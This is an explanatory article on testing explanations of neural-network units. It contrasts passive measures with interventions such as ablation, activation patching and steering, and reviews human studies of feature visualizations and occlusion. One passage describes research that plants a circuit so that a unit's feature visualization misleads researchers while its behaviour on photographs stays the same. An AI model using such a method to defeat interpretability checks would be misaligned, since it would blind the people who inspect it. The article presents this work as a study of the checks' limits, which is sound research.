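# Causal understanding of neural network units: interventional tests and passive measures of explanation quality

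## What a unit responds to and what it changes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category label or a prediction of the next word. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, but it does not specify what the numbers in between mean. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they mean, often by studying one component at a time. A researcher picks a component, proposes a description such as "responds to dog faces", and then needs a way to check it.

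Understanding a unit causally means knowing what makes its value rise or fall and what its value changes later in the network. Researchers can run the network on many inputs and record when the unit is active, or they can change something in the input or inside the network and observe the effect. They disagree about whether recording alone can ever provide causal understanding. In *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that the problem is partly one of terminology, because researchers use words like "mechanism" and "feature" for quantities that only quite different experiments could measure.

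### Units and activations

A unit is any component whose activity can be expressed as a single number, its activation, for each input or, when the input is text, for each position in it. The simplest example is a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any single entry in the list of numbers that a layer outputs. Image networks also have channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image to produce a grid of values called a feature map, which researchers average or sum to get one number.

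Neurons can be awkward things to describe, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few of the features are active at once. If that is right, the natural units are directions in the space of activations, and someone has to find them. The most popular tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two steps:

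a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the vector of activations from the network under study, and σ is a function whose output is never negative. The vector a is much longer than x and mostly zeros. Each entry of a is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalizes activity in a, so that few features are active at once.

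That objective does not include what the network does with the activations afterwards, and Mueller and colleagues classify the SAE as a correlational method. The SAE also reconstructs the activations imperfectly. In 2024, researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

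### The two links

A unit sits in the middle of a causal chain. The input affects the unit, and the unit affects the output:

input → unit → output

In causal analysis, a unit is a mediator between the network's input and its output, and Mueller and colleagues treat every component of a network this way. A description of a unit can be about the link from the input to the unit ("responds to dog faces") or the link from the unit to the output ("makes the answer 'dog' more likely"). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly states that an account of a component's role can explain what causes its activation or what happens after it, and preferably explains both.

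What a unit responds to and what it changes depend on different weights. The computation from the input to the unit determines when the unit is active, and the computation from the unit to the output determines what effect it has. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, the encoder weights determine how strongly a feature activates, while the decoder weights determine the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training may well align the two, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

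### Passive measures and interventions

Researchers compute a passive measure of an explanation's quality from the unit's activations on unedited inputs, without changing the network. Usually, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate the unit most and describes what they have in common. The score reflects how well this description predicts the unit's activations on other inputs. When a language model makes the predictions, the correlation between predicted and real activations is called the simulation score.

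Such a score depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which human annotators read very different meanings into the same directions depending on which dataset the top examples came from. Joshi and colleagues take a good score as evidence that the description separates the texts that activate the feature from those that do not, but not as confirmation of the feature's causal role.

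An interventional test changes one thing and checks whether the resulting change matches the explanation. An input-side intervention changes the input, for example by covering part of an image, and measures the unit's activation. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class and the total activation of one feature map in the fifth layer, the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

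In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the two measurements agreed: covering the dog's face lowered both the map's activation and the probability of "pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the map responded to some lettering, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, which contained several objects, the map responded to the human faces, while the answer depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute these differences to the classifier's use of many feature maps. They edited only the photographs, so their first measurement tests the link from the image to one map, and their second tests the whole route from image to answer through every map at once, which means that neither isolates what the one map contributes to the answer.

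For that, one needs a unit-side intervention: let the network run on an input, overwrite the unit's activation with a chosen value, let the rest of the computation go ahead, and measure the output. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect. If m is some measure of the output on input x, and the unit z would naturally have the value z₁, then the effect of changing it to z₂ is

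m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Most experiments on units use one of three versions of this.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. For example, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) sets a neuron's activation in an image classifier to zero, measures the effects on accuracy and loss, each as a fraction of the model's total, and defines the neuron's impact as the average of the two.

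An interchange intervention runs the network on one input with a unit set to the value it had on another. Many papers call this activation patching, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating the two terms as synonyms. A researcher might run a language model on a prompt about the capital of France, patch in activations from the same prompt about Italy, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This test identifies components that carry the difference between the two prompts. It does not detect components that carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

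Steering raises or lowers a unit or a direction while a model generates text, to change what it writes. The method Arad and colleagues follow takes the largest feature activation on the prompt, multiplies it by a steering factor, and adds the product to the activation of the chosen SAE feature. It then passes the altered list of feature activations through the decoder and back into the model.

### Seeing a value and setting it

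The difference between recording and intervening has a standard notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He dates the rules for calculating with it, the do-calculus, to 1995 in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012). Write u for a unit's activation, a for some particular value, and y for the network's output. Two expressions then look much alike:

- P(y | u = a) is the distribution of outputs over those inputs on which the unit happens to have the value a. To estimate it, run the unaltered network on many inputs, keep the ones where u equals a, and tabulate y.
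- P(y | do(u = a)) is the distribution of outputs when the experimenter sets the unit to a. To estimate it, run the network on all the inputs, overwrite u with a every time, and tabulate y.

The first procedure selects inputs and the second alters the computation. Geiger and colleagues define this alteration as a hard intervention, which sets a variable to a constant, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Such an intervention is often an idealisation in economics or medicine, but in a neural network a line of code can perform it exactly and repeatedly.

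The two distributions can differ when something else influences both u and y. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that inputs that naturally have u = a may be unusual in other ways that also affect y. Setting u to a disconnects u from whatever normally determines it, so those other differences no longer accompany u = a.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives nearly the smallest possible example of the difference between observing a variable and setting it, with a machine-checked proof. A hidden variable U is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two other variables, X and Y, each copy U, and there is no arrow from X to Y. Observing that X = 1 shows that U = 1, and therefore that Y = 1 with certainty. If X is instead set to 1, this gives no information about U, so the probability that Y = 1 is still p.

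Every unit in a network depends on the same input, so a common cause is always present. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations h at some layer predict refusal very well, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y). The activations might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal by separate routes. The prediction would be equally good in both cases. To distinguish them, Joshi and colleagues compare the baseline p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)), where h̃ is a value the experimenter substitutes for h.

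The same contrast applies one link earlier, between the image and the unit. A unit's activity on images that happen to contain no dog face may differ from its activity on images after someone covers the dog faces.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 images, a unit u has activation 2 when a dog's eye is visible and 0 when it is not. 49 images show both a dog's eye and a dog's face, and 49 show neither. Of the other two, one is a close-up of an eye with the rest of the face out of frame, and the other shows a dog with hair over its eyes. A second unit, v, always has the same value as u, and the network's output is y = 0·u + 3·v.

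| Number of images | Dog face | Dog eye | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 49 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can start with u alone. Suppose a researcher looks at the images that activate u and labels the unit "dog face". The label correctly predicts the activation on 98 out of 100 images, and its correlation with the activation is 0.96. This explanation scores very high on passive measures.

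Now take one of the 49 images with both a face and an eye. Cover the eye, and u goes from 2 to 0. Cover the rest of the face and leave the eye, and u stays at 2. The label "dog face" gets both results wrong. In the dataset as it stands, u is active in only 1 of the 50 images without a dog face. If the researcher covers the rest of the face wherever there is one, in all 100 images, u is active in 50 of them, exactly as many as before. (The two odd images point to the same conclusion, but a score over all hundred hardly registers them.)

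So the researcher corrects the label to "dog eye", which correctly describes what u responds to and now predicts every activation and every result of covering something up. The output also follows u perfectly, with y at 6 whenever u is 2 and at 0 whenever u is 0. This suggests, but does not establish, that the network uses u to get from dog eyes to its output.

Setting u to zero on an image with an eye, however, leaves the output at 0·0 + 3·2 = 6. Setting v to zero instead lowers it to 0. P(y = 6 | u = 2) is 1, while P(y = 6 | do(u = 2)) is 0.5, the share of images with a visible eye. The structure is the same as for the copied variable U, with the eye in place of U. Information about the eye can be read off u's activation, and in that sense u encodes it. But the network does not use the information in u, since changing u changes nothing that depends on the eye.

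*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a standard example of the same gap from neuroscience. A good enough decoder could identify the object a person is looking at from retinal activity, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. The paper also cites an experiment on language networks in which researchers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs. A classifier could detect the property from the networks' activations, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

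The two mistakes in the toy network concern different links. "Dog face" was wrong about what drives u, as covering parts of the image showed. The other mistake was the belief that u drives the output. Covering parts of the image and measuring u could not have revealed this second mistake, because "dog eye" passes every such test.

A wrong label can also pass a test of the unit's effect on the output. Suppose the researcher still has the label "dog face", applies it to v, which is an eye unit, and ablates v. The output falls from 6 to 0 on 49 of the 50 images with a dog face and changes on only one of the 50 without. This confirms that v drives the output, but not that v responds to dog faces, because passing a test of one link gives no evidence about the other.

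Some recent work on steering builds this separation into its procedure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) starts with a passive step, which ranks SAE features by a contrast score (how often a feature is active on task prompts minus how often it is active on neutral prompts) and keeps the top 300. It then clamps each remaining feature to a reference value, sums the absolute changes in the model's output probabilities, averages this sum over a separate set of prompts, and discards any feature that scores below 0.01. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features ranked highest by activation statistics were not reliably the best ones to steer with, which is a reason not to stop after such a ranking. In the toy network, u and v would tie for first place on the contrast score, but the second step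 would discard u because its score there would be exactly zero.

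## Human tests of recognising what a unit responds to

Explanations of a unit are meant to help people understand it, so researchers often evaluate an explanation by testing whether people who have seen it can recognise what activates the unit. The explanation is often a set of images that activate the unit strongly, rather than a sentence, and participants have to work out what the images have in common. Most of these tests use unedited photographs, so their results are passive measures. The tests concern only the link from the input to the unit.

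### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first experiment on how well people can predict activations in the intermediate layers of an image network. They used Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each unit was one feature map, averaged over all positions in the image.

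In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. Between them are two unedited photographs, the query images. One comes from the top end of the unit's activations over 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the other from the bottom end. The participant clicks a number next to the photograph they expect to activate the unit more, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). The screen then shows the correct answer. Random guessing would be right in about half the trials.

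The researchers varied the reference images. One condition used photographs from ImageNet. Another used feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that an optimisation procedure produces by adjusting the pixels step by step to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. A third condition had no reference images.

Ten people familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations (margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

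In a second experiment, 23 participants tested on 80 other units again did better with photographs (91 ± 3%) than with feature visualizations (72 ± 4%). When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were 73% for photographs and about 65% for feature visualizations. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, units that researchers had hand-picked as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

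Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance they could, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical result. A correct click also doesn't show what the participant noticed. The easier units tended to have reference images with clear shapes or parts of objects, but the researchers write that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and that they did not know how the participants had done it.

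### Why photographs helped more than synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple baseline that they expected feature visualization to outperform, but the photographs did better. They discuss possible reasons but did not test them experimentally. One is that the query images were also photographs, and so resembled the natural reference images more closely than they resembled the synthetic ones. The researchers anticipate the objection that this is unfair, and reply that people want an explanation to describe how the unit behaves on natural inputs. A few participants also said that the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of.

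Photographs may have had a further advantage that has little to do with what drives the unit. Suppose a unit responds to the texture of grass. The photographs that activate it most will show grass, but many will also show cows, fences and open sky, and so will many of the strongly activating query images. A participant can choose the correct query image by matching any of these. A feature visualization of the same unit might show only the texture.

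Supporters of feature visualization consider it a strength that the image doesn't have to look natural, because it can then show more precisely which features the unit is sensitive to. In a recognition task, this precision could hurt performance by removing clues that help people pick out the right photograph. The experiment can't show whether this happened, but it does show that any extra precision of the synthetic images did not help people predict responses to photographs.

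### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish two ways of testing whether a person understands a model. In forward simulation, the person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the model's output, and predicts what a change to the input would do or finds a change that would produce a different output. Borowski and colleagues classify their task as forward simulation, with the unit's activation in place of the model's final output.

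A participant can choose correctly between the two images without knowing which difference between them affects the unit's activation, because the photographs differ in almost everything, including their subject, background, colours and lighting. So although the participant compares the unit's activation on two inputs, the task does not require a judgement about the effect of a particular change. A counterfactual version would change only one feature of a photograph, for example by covering part of it, as some of the same researchers did in a later experiment.

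A wrong explanation can pass forward simulation if it picks out the right photographs, but to pass counterfactual simulation it must also pick out the right part of the photograph.

### Larger networks and harder trials

By 2023, image networks were far larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to hope that their units were also easier to understand. Networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions, and larger networks have more units, so they may rely less on superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer units were easier to understand by running the two-photograph task online with units from nine networks.

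The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people saw each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs, whichever network the unit came from. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Photographs again helped more than feature visualizations in every network where the researchers compared the two.

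The 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of query images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the networks with the same reference images but less extreme query images, drawn from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to chance. The units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy with the less extreme query images.

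The harder task would be unfair if a unit's highest activations formed a separate group with a different cause from the rest. The researchers checked and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. It seems that participants had learned what the most extreme images looked like, and that this did not help them much in predicting how the unit responded to slightly less extreme ones. Researchers could address this weakness without any intervention by choosing reference and query images from the whole range of activations.

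Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated alternatives. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced one, the Machine Interpretability Score, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score rates each unit without any human responses and correlates well with the human results. According to *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an online companion to the paper, it also reproduces the ranking of the networks from the 2023 experiment.

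In a workshop version under the same title, the researchers say they validated the score in an "interventional" experiment with people. That experiment tested how well the score predicts human performance, so it is not an interventional test of a unit. A score that predicts success at recognition also shares the limitations of the recognition task. It can be high for a unit that responds to something other than what people think they see, or that has no effect on the network's output. The score also measures only how recognisable a unit's pattern is and does not describe the pattern.

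### Visualizations that mislead

Participants in the harder trials could hardly use feature visualizations. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its behaviour on natural images.

Images produced during optimisation look very different from photographs, so their method adds a small circuit to the network that detects which kind of image it is receiving. The circuit lets the unit's usual signal through when the input is a photograph, so the unit responds to photographs as it did before. If the input is a synthetic image, the circuit substitutes another signal, and the optimisation then produces whatever picture the circuit's builder chose. Zimmermann and colleagues cite the result as showing that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable.

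Ordinary networks don't contain circuits planted to deceive researchers, so this result alone proves only that such a mismatch is possible. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmanipulated networks process feature visualizations very differently from photographs, which weakens the case for treating a synthetic image as a purer picture of what drives a unit on natural inputs.

A recognition test would detect the bad explanation in this case, even though the test involves no intervention. Participants who had only the planted visualizations would have no useful information about the query photographs, so their accuracy should fall to around 50%.

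### Ratings and annotations

Some studies ask people for a judgement about an explanation instead of a prediction. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, study explanations in the form of short logical formulas, such as ((Cat OR Dog) AND Brown). An algorithm searches for the formula that best matches the places in the images where a neuron is active. It measures the match by intersection over union, the number of pixels that lie in both regions divided by the number that lie in at least one of them:

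IoU = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|

Here A is the region where the neuron's activation falls within a chosen range, and L is the region where the formula is true. Computing L requires the location of each concept in each image. La Rosa and Gilpin compare three sources for these locations: human annotations, a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, and their own method, which uses a model that can search for any concept the user names.

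They recruited 100 people for a user study and excluded three who finished suspiciously quickly. There were 60 questions for each of two networks, one trained to classify scenes and the other to identify bird species, and each question about a network concerned a different neuron. Participants saw a formula and a sample of images in which only the regions that activated the neuron were visible. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of the formula's concepts were:

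- aligned, meaning that the concept appears in at least some of the visible regions;
- precise, meaning that the concept is as specific as what the regions show;
- relevant, meaning that the concept helps to distinguish between the categories in the network's task.

A high alignment or precision score means that people can see the named concepts in the regions where the neuron is active. A high relevance score means that people think the concept would be useful for the task, such as telling bird species apart. It doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output, since the network might not use the neuron for that task, or at all.

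The results for the bird network show how lenient ratings can be. The overlap figures below are averages over all 2,048 neurons that La Rosa and Gilpin analysed, for the same range of high activations as in their user study.

| Source of concept locations | Overlap (IoU) | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations (from a different set of images) | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
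| Fixed-vocabulary model | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open-vocabulary model | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The fixed-vocabulary method has the lowest overlap with the neurons' activity but the highest alignment rating. Its formulas always included the concept "bird", and every image in the dataset shows a bird. Participants also gave it good ratings for precision, sometimes when the visible regions contained only heads or wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to mark down a label that is true of every image they see. They conclude that quantitative measures such as overlap should remain the main way to evaluate these explanations. Overlap would penalise "bird" for covering too much of the image, but it is also a passive measure.

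Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave participants a more demanding task. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of image networks and picked two strongly active features from one autoencoder. For each feature, participants first saw five photographs of birds, each divided into a 4 × 4 grid, with the feature's activation (low, medium or high) marked on every square. They wrote down the concept they thought the feature responded to. They then saw ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones, and filled in the activation for all 16 squares of each.

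The score is the correlation between a participant's values and the real ones, so it is a human counterpart of the simulation score. A high score means the participant can predict where in a new photograph the feature will be active. This is finer-grained than choosing between two whole photographs, but it is still forward simulation because all the photographs are unedited.

Chiaburu and colleagues kept 16 of the 21 people who started and removed those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which probably raised the averages somewhat. The average correlation was 0.51 for a feature that responded to branches and 0.63 for one that responded to water. A language model doing the same task from text captions of the squares scored 0.66 and 0.88. The researchers selected these two features for their strong activations, and two are too few to say much about sparse autoencoders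 in general. The study's main purpose was to check the automated score against human judgement. The two correlated at 0.62 over 14 photographs, with a wide confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

### Features that occur together

People who do well at these tasks have found a real pattern in how the unit responds to photographs like these, one they can learn from examples and use on new cases. They can often put the pattern into words. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants independently named branches for one feature and water for the other. Participants in the original two-photograph experiment were close to chance without reference images, so they could not have relied on general intuitions about which images activate networks.

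The regularity may involve several features that usually appear together, and then the result doesn't show which of them the unit responds to. La Rosa and Gilpin found many such combinations when they compared formulas based on human annotations with formulas based on their own method for the same neurons. For 8% of the concepts, the two methods gave different concepts that appeared together in more than 75% of the images activating the explanation, such as "traffic light" and "road". For another 17%, the two concepts appeared together in more than half of these images. Some of these pairs differ only in name, such as "mountain" and "hill", but responding to traffic lights is different from responding to roads.

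The size of the problem is easy to calculate for the hypothetical unit u, which responds to dogs' eyes in a set of 100 images where eyes and faces nearly always appear together. Suppose a participant believes that u responds to dogs' faces. The trial consists of one random image that activates u and one that doesn't, and the participant picks the one with a face, or guesses if both or neither have one. The active image has a face with probability 49/50, and the inactive image lacks one with the same probability, so the expected accuracy is

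(49/50)² + ½ · 2 · (49/50)(1/50) = 0.98.

A participant who knew that u responds to eyes would score 100%, two percentage points more than one who believed the wrong explanation. That difference is about the same as the margin of error for photographs in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

Collecting more responses would make the estimate more accurate, but hardly any of the trials would distinguish the two explanations. The same ambiguity arose in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, where some participants attributed the water feature to the texture of ripples and waves, some to the way water reflects light, and at least one to its colour. If the water in the photographs is nearly always both rippled and blue, all of these people will mark roughly the same squares. To find out who is right, a researcher needs photographs of water that is rippled but not blue, or blue but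 not rippled. If the dataset has too few of them, the remaining option is to edit the water in the photographs and measure the feature again.

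## A human test of predicting what an occlusion does to a unit

A researcher can cover part of a photograph and ask people how this changes a unit's activation, instead of asking which of two photographs activates the unit more. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on Inception V1, the network from the original two-photograph task, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They describe it as the first quantitative evaluation of whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit's activations.

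### The claim under test

A 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did much to popularize feature visualizations. Supporters claim that these synthetic images isolate the features that cause a unit to respond, while photographs also show things that only occur alongside those features. For example, a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always shows the dog's face too, but a visualization might show only the eye.

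Zimmermann and colleagues had several reasons for doubt. The optimisation needs extra constraints to produce a recognisable picture, and these may affect what the picture shows. A visualization also shows only what maximises the activation, and understanding a function usually requires knowing more than where its maximum is. Finally, people might not be able to extract the right information even if the image contains it.

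The test is based on the idea that someone who understands a cause can predict what happens when it changes. If people learn from a visualization which part of an image activates a unit, they should be able to predict how covering that part will affect the activation. They should also predict this better than people who saw other kinds of images or none.

### How a trial works

The researchers picked 18 units at random, one from each of two branches (parallel paths) in nine layers. A unit was again a channel averaged over all positions. From a set of about 600,000 photographs, they took ten of those that activated each unit most strongly.

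They then moved a 90 × 90 pixel patch over each photograph, filled it with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and recorded the unit's activation at every position. They kept two copies of each photograph, one with the patch where the activation was lowest and one with the patch where it was highest. The patch was 40% as wide as the image, so it covered about 16% of the area.

Participants saw the uncovered photograph above the two copies and chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more strongly. The instructions did not mention units or activations, and asked instead which image a machine would "favour". Alongside, participants saw one of five sets of reference images:

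- synthetic: nine feature visualizations of the unit;
- natural: nine other photographs that activate the unit very strongly;
- mixed: five of these photographs and four feature visualizations;
- blurred: the nine photographs, blurred except for the square region that keeps the activation highest when everything else is blurred;
- none: no reference images.

Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants practised on blocks of four easy trials and had to get a whole block right before continuing, except in the condition without references, where they had nothing to learn the answers from. They then did 18 main trials, mixed with three catch trials with obvious answers.

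The researchers fixed their exclusion rules before collecting the data. They excluded anyone who needed more than five practice blocks, got more than one catch trial wrong, always chose the same side, or spent an implausible amount of time on the instructions or the experiment. The paper's first two authors also did every trial in every condition, to estimate the best performance to expect from people who understood the task and tried hard.

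### Results

Participants who saw feature visualizations chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials (the abstract gives 68%). Those who saw natural, mixed or blurred images scored 66% to 67%, and those who saw no reference images scored 60 ± 3%. The group without reference images did significantly worse than each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness among the online participants is unlikely to explain their low scores.

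Feature visualizations therefore improved accuracy by 7 points, or by 8 according to the abstract. Participants without references scored 40 points below a perfect score, so the visualizations closed about a fifth of that gap.

This estimate depends on having a group that saw no explanation. People in that group knew nothing about the unit but still scored 10 points above chance, so comparing the 67% only with random guessing would overstate the benefit of the visualizations as 17 points instead of 7.

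Simple rules that ignore the reference images do about as well. One rule is to choose the copy in which the main object is less covered. To apply it, three of the researchers labelled the photographs by hand, and where there was no clear main object, they counted the trial as a coin flip. The rule was right in 63 ± 1% of trials. Another rule, which chooses the copy whose patch hides the more uniform region, such as blue sky, also scored 63%. When the researchers combined their three object labels by majority vote, the first rule reached 70%, more than the average in any group of online participants. (A majority vote among participants might have improved their scores too.)

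These rules probably work because the network learned to classify objects, so many of its units respond to parts of objects. A participant who assumes this can beat random guessing without any information about the particular unit. The researchers compared some of the rules with participants' choices trial by trial. The rule that matched most closely chooses the copy whose patch hides the region people are less likely to look at, as predicted by a separate model. The researchers left the main-object rule out of this comparison because about a third of its trials had no clear answer.

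Participants agreed with one another only moderately. The average values of Cohen's kappa were no higher than about 0.40, where 0 means two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Participants who saw unmodified photographs made more similar choices than those who saw only feature visualizations.

Accuracy also varied a lot between units. Participants scored at or slightly above chance on most units and much higher on a few. The reference images for one easy unit, in the eighth layer, clearly shared something yellow and black. For one unit in the second layer, participants did clearly worse than chance, which suggests that their assumptions about it were wrong. Participants tended to do better when the difference in activation between the two copies was larger relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph.

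### Comparison with the recognition task

Before running the new experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task with 260 online participants to check that people recruited this way would give sensible data. That task used nine of the same 18 units, so the two tasks can be compared fairly directly.

| | Recognition task | Occlusion task |
|---|---|---|
| Images to choose between | Two different photographs | Two copies of one photograph |
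| What differs between them | Almost everything | The position of the patch |
| Question | Which photograph activates the unit more? | Which copy activates the unit more? |
| Reference images | Nine strongly activating, nine weakly activating | Nine strongly activating |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| People without references | Little better than 50% | 60% |
| Online, with photographs | 84% | 66–67% |
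| Online, with feature visualizations | 65% | 67% |

Photographs were 19 points better than feature visualizations in the recognition task but no better in the occlusion task. One possible reason is that the two copies of a photograph in the occlusion task share a background, so participants can't use the usual surroundings of whatever activates the unit as a clue. The occlusion task may also have been too hard for any set of images to make much difference. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for one kind of image.

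Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the recognition task also needs a control group. They took trials from the 2023 comparison of nine networks and replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what it responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units from ViT-B/32, because participants could still see the weakly activating images and rule out whichever query photograph resembled them. In the original comparison, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher if each score is measured from its own baseline.

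The occlusion task intervenes on the input. The researchers changed the photograph and not the unit, so the task tests only what drives the unit. A participant could get every trial right for a unit that has no effect on the output, such as the dog-eye unit u in the toy network.

### Where the difficulty lies

A low score could mean that the images are poor explanations, that the units have no simple description, or that the task fails to measure what people know. A high score would also have needed careful interpretation because of how the researchers chose the patches.

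Suppose the unit responds to dogs' eyes, but a participant believes it responds to dogs' faces. In a typical photograph, the patch that lowers the activation most will cover the eyes and much of the face. The patch that lowers it least will probably be in the background. The participant will correctly choose the copy with the visible face. The wrong explanation would fail only in unusual photographs, such as close-ups where the patch covers the eyes but leaves most of the face visible.

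The test therefore rarely separates "eye" from "face", the example the researchers used to illustrate the supposed advantage of feature visualizations. Separating them would require a small patch over the eyes in one copy and a patch over the rest of the face in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a patch of fixed size and shape limited how precisely they could cover the relevant part of an image. They chose the two most extreme positions to make the task as easy as possible. This makes the low scores more striking, but it would have made high scores less informative.

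The fixed patch could also make the test underestimate what participants understand about a unit. A unit that responds to grass texture may stay active when a patch covers one part of a lawn, because its activation is an average over the whole image. The two copies would then have similar activations, and a participant who correctly identified grass would have little basis for choosing between them. This would fit the finding that trials with small differences in activation were harder.

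Another concern is that the network might process photographs with a square patch unusually, because such images are unnatural. The researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each image with and without the patch, and found agreement for 97.8% of images. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but a single unit could still react to the patch itself, such as its edges, without changing the labels.

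The test also covers only photographs that activate the unit very strongly. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations in the recognition task in 2023, accuracy dropped sharply. The occlusion results may also not hold for the moderate activations that make up most of a unit's range.

The blurred images show participants which part of each reference photograph matters most to the unit, using a region the same size as the patch. Blurring made no measurable difference, which suggests that the main problem isn't that photographs fail to show which part matters, although the loss of context may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Perhaps many of the units respond to something that people can't easily identify even when looking straight at it.

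However, better images can help for at least some units. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) repeated the occlusion task for VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), with 174 participants. They compared the 2017 method with their own, MACO, which sets the strength of each spatial frequency to its average in natural images and optimises only how the frequencies line up.

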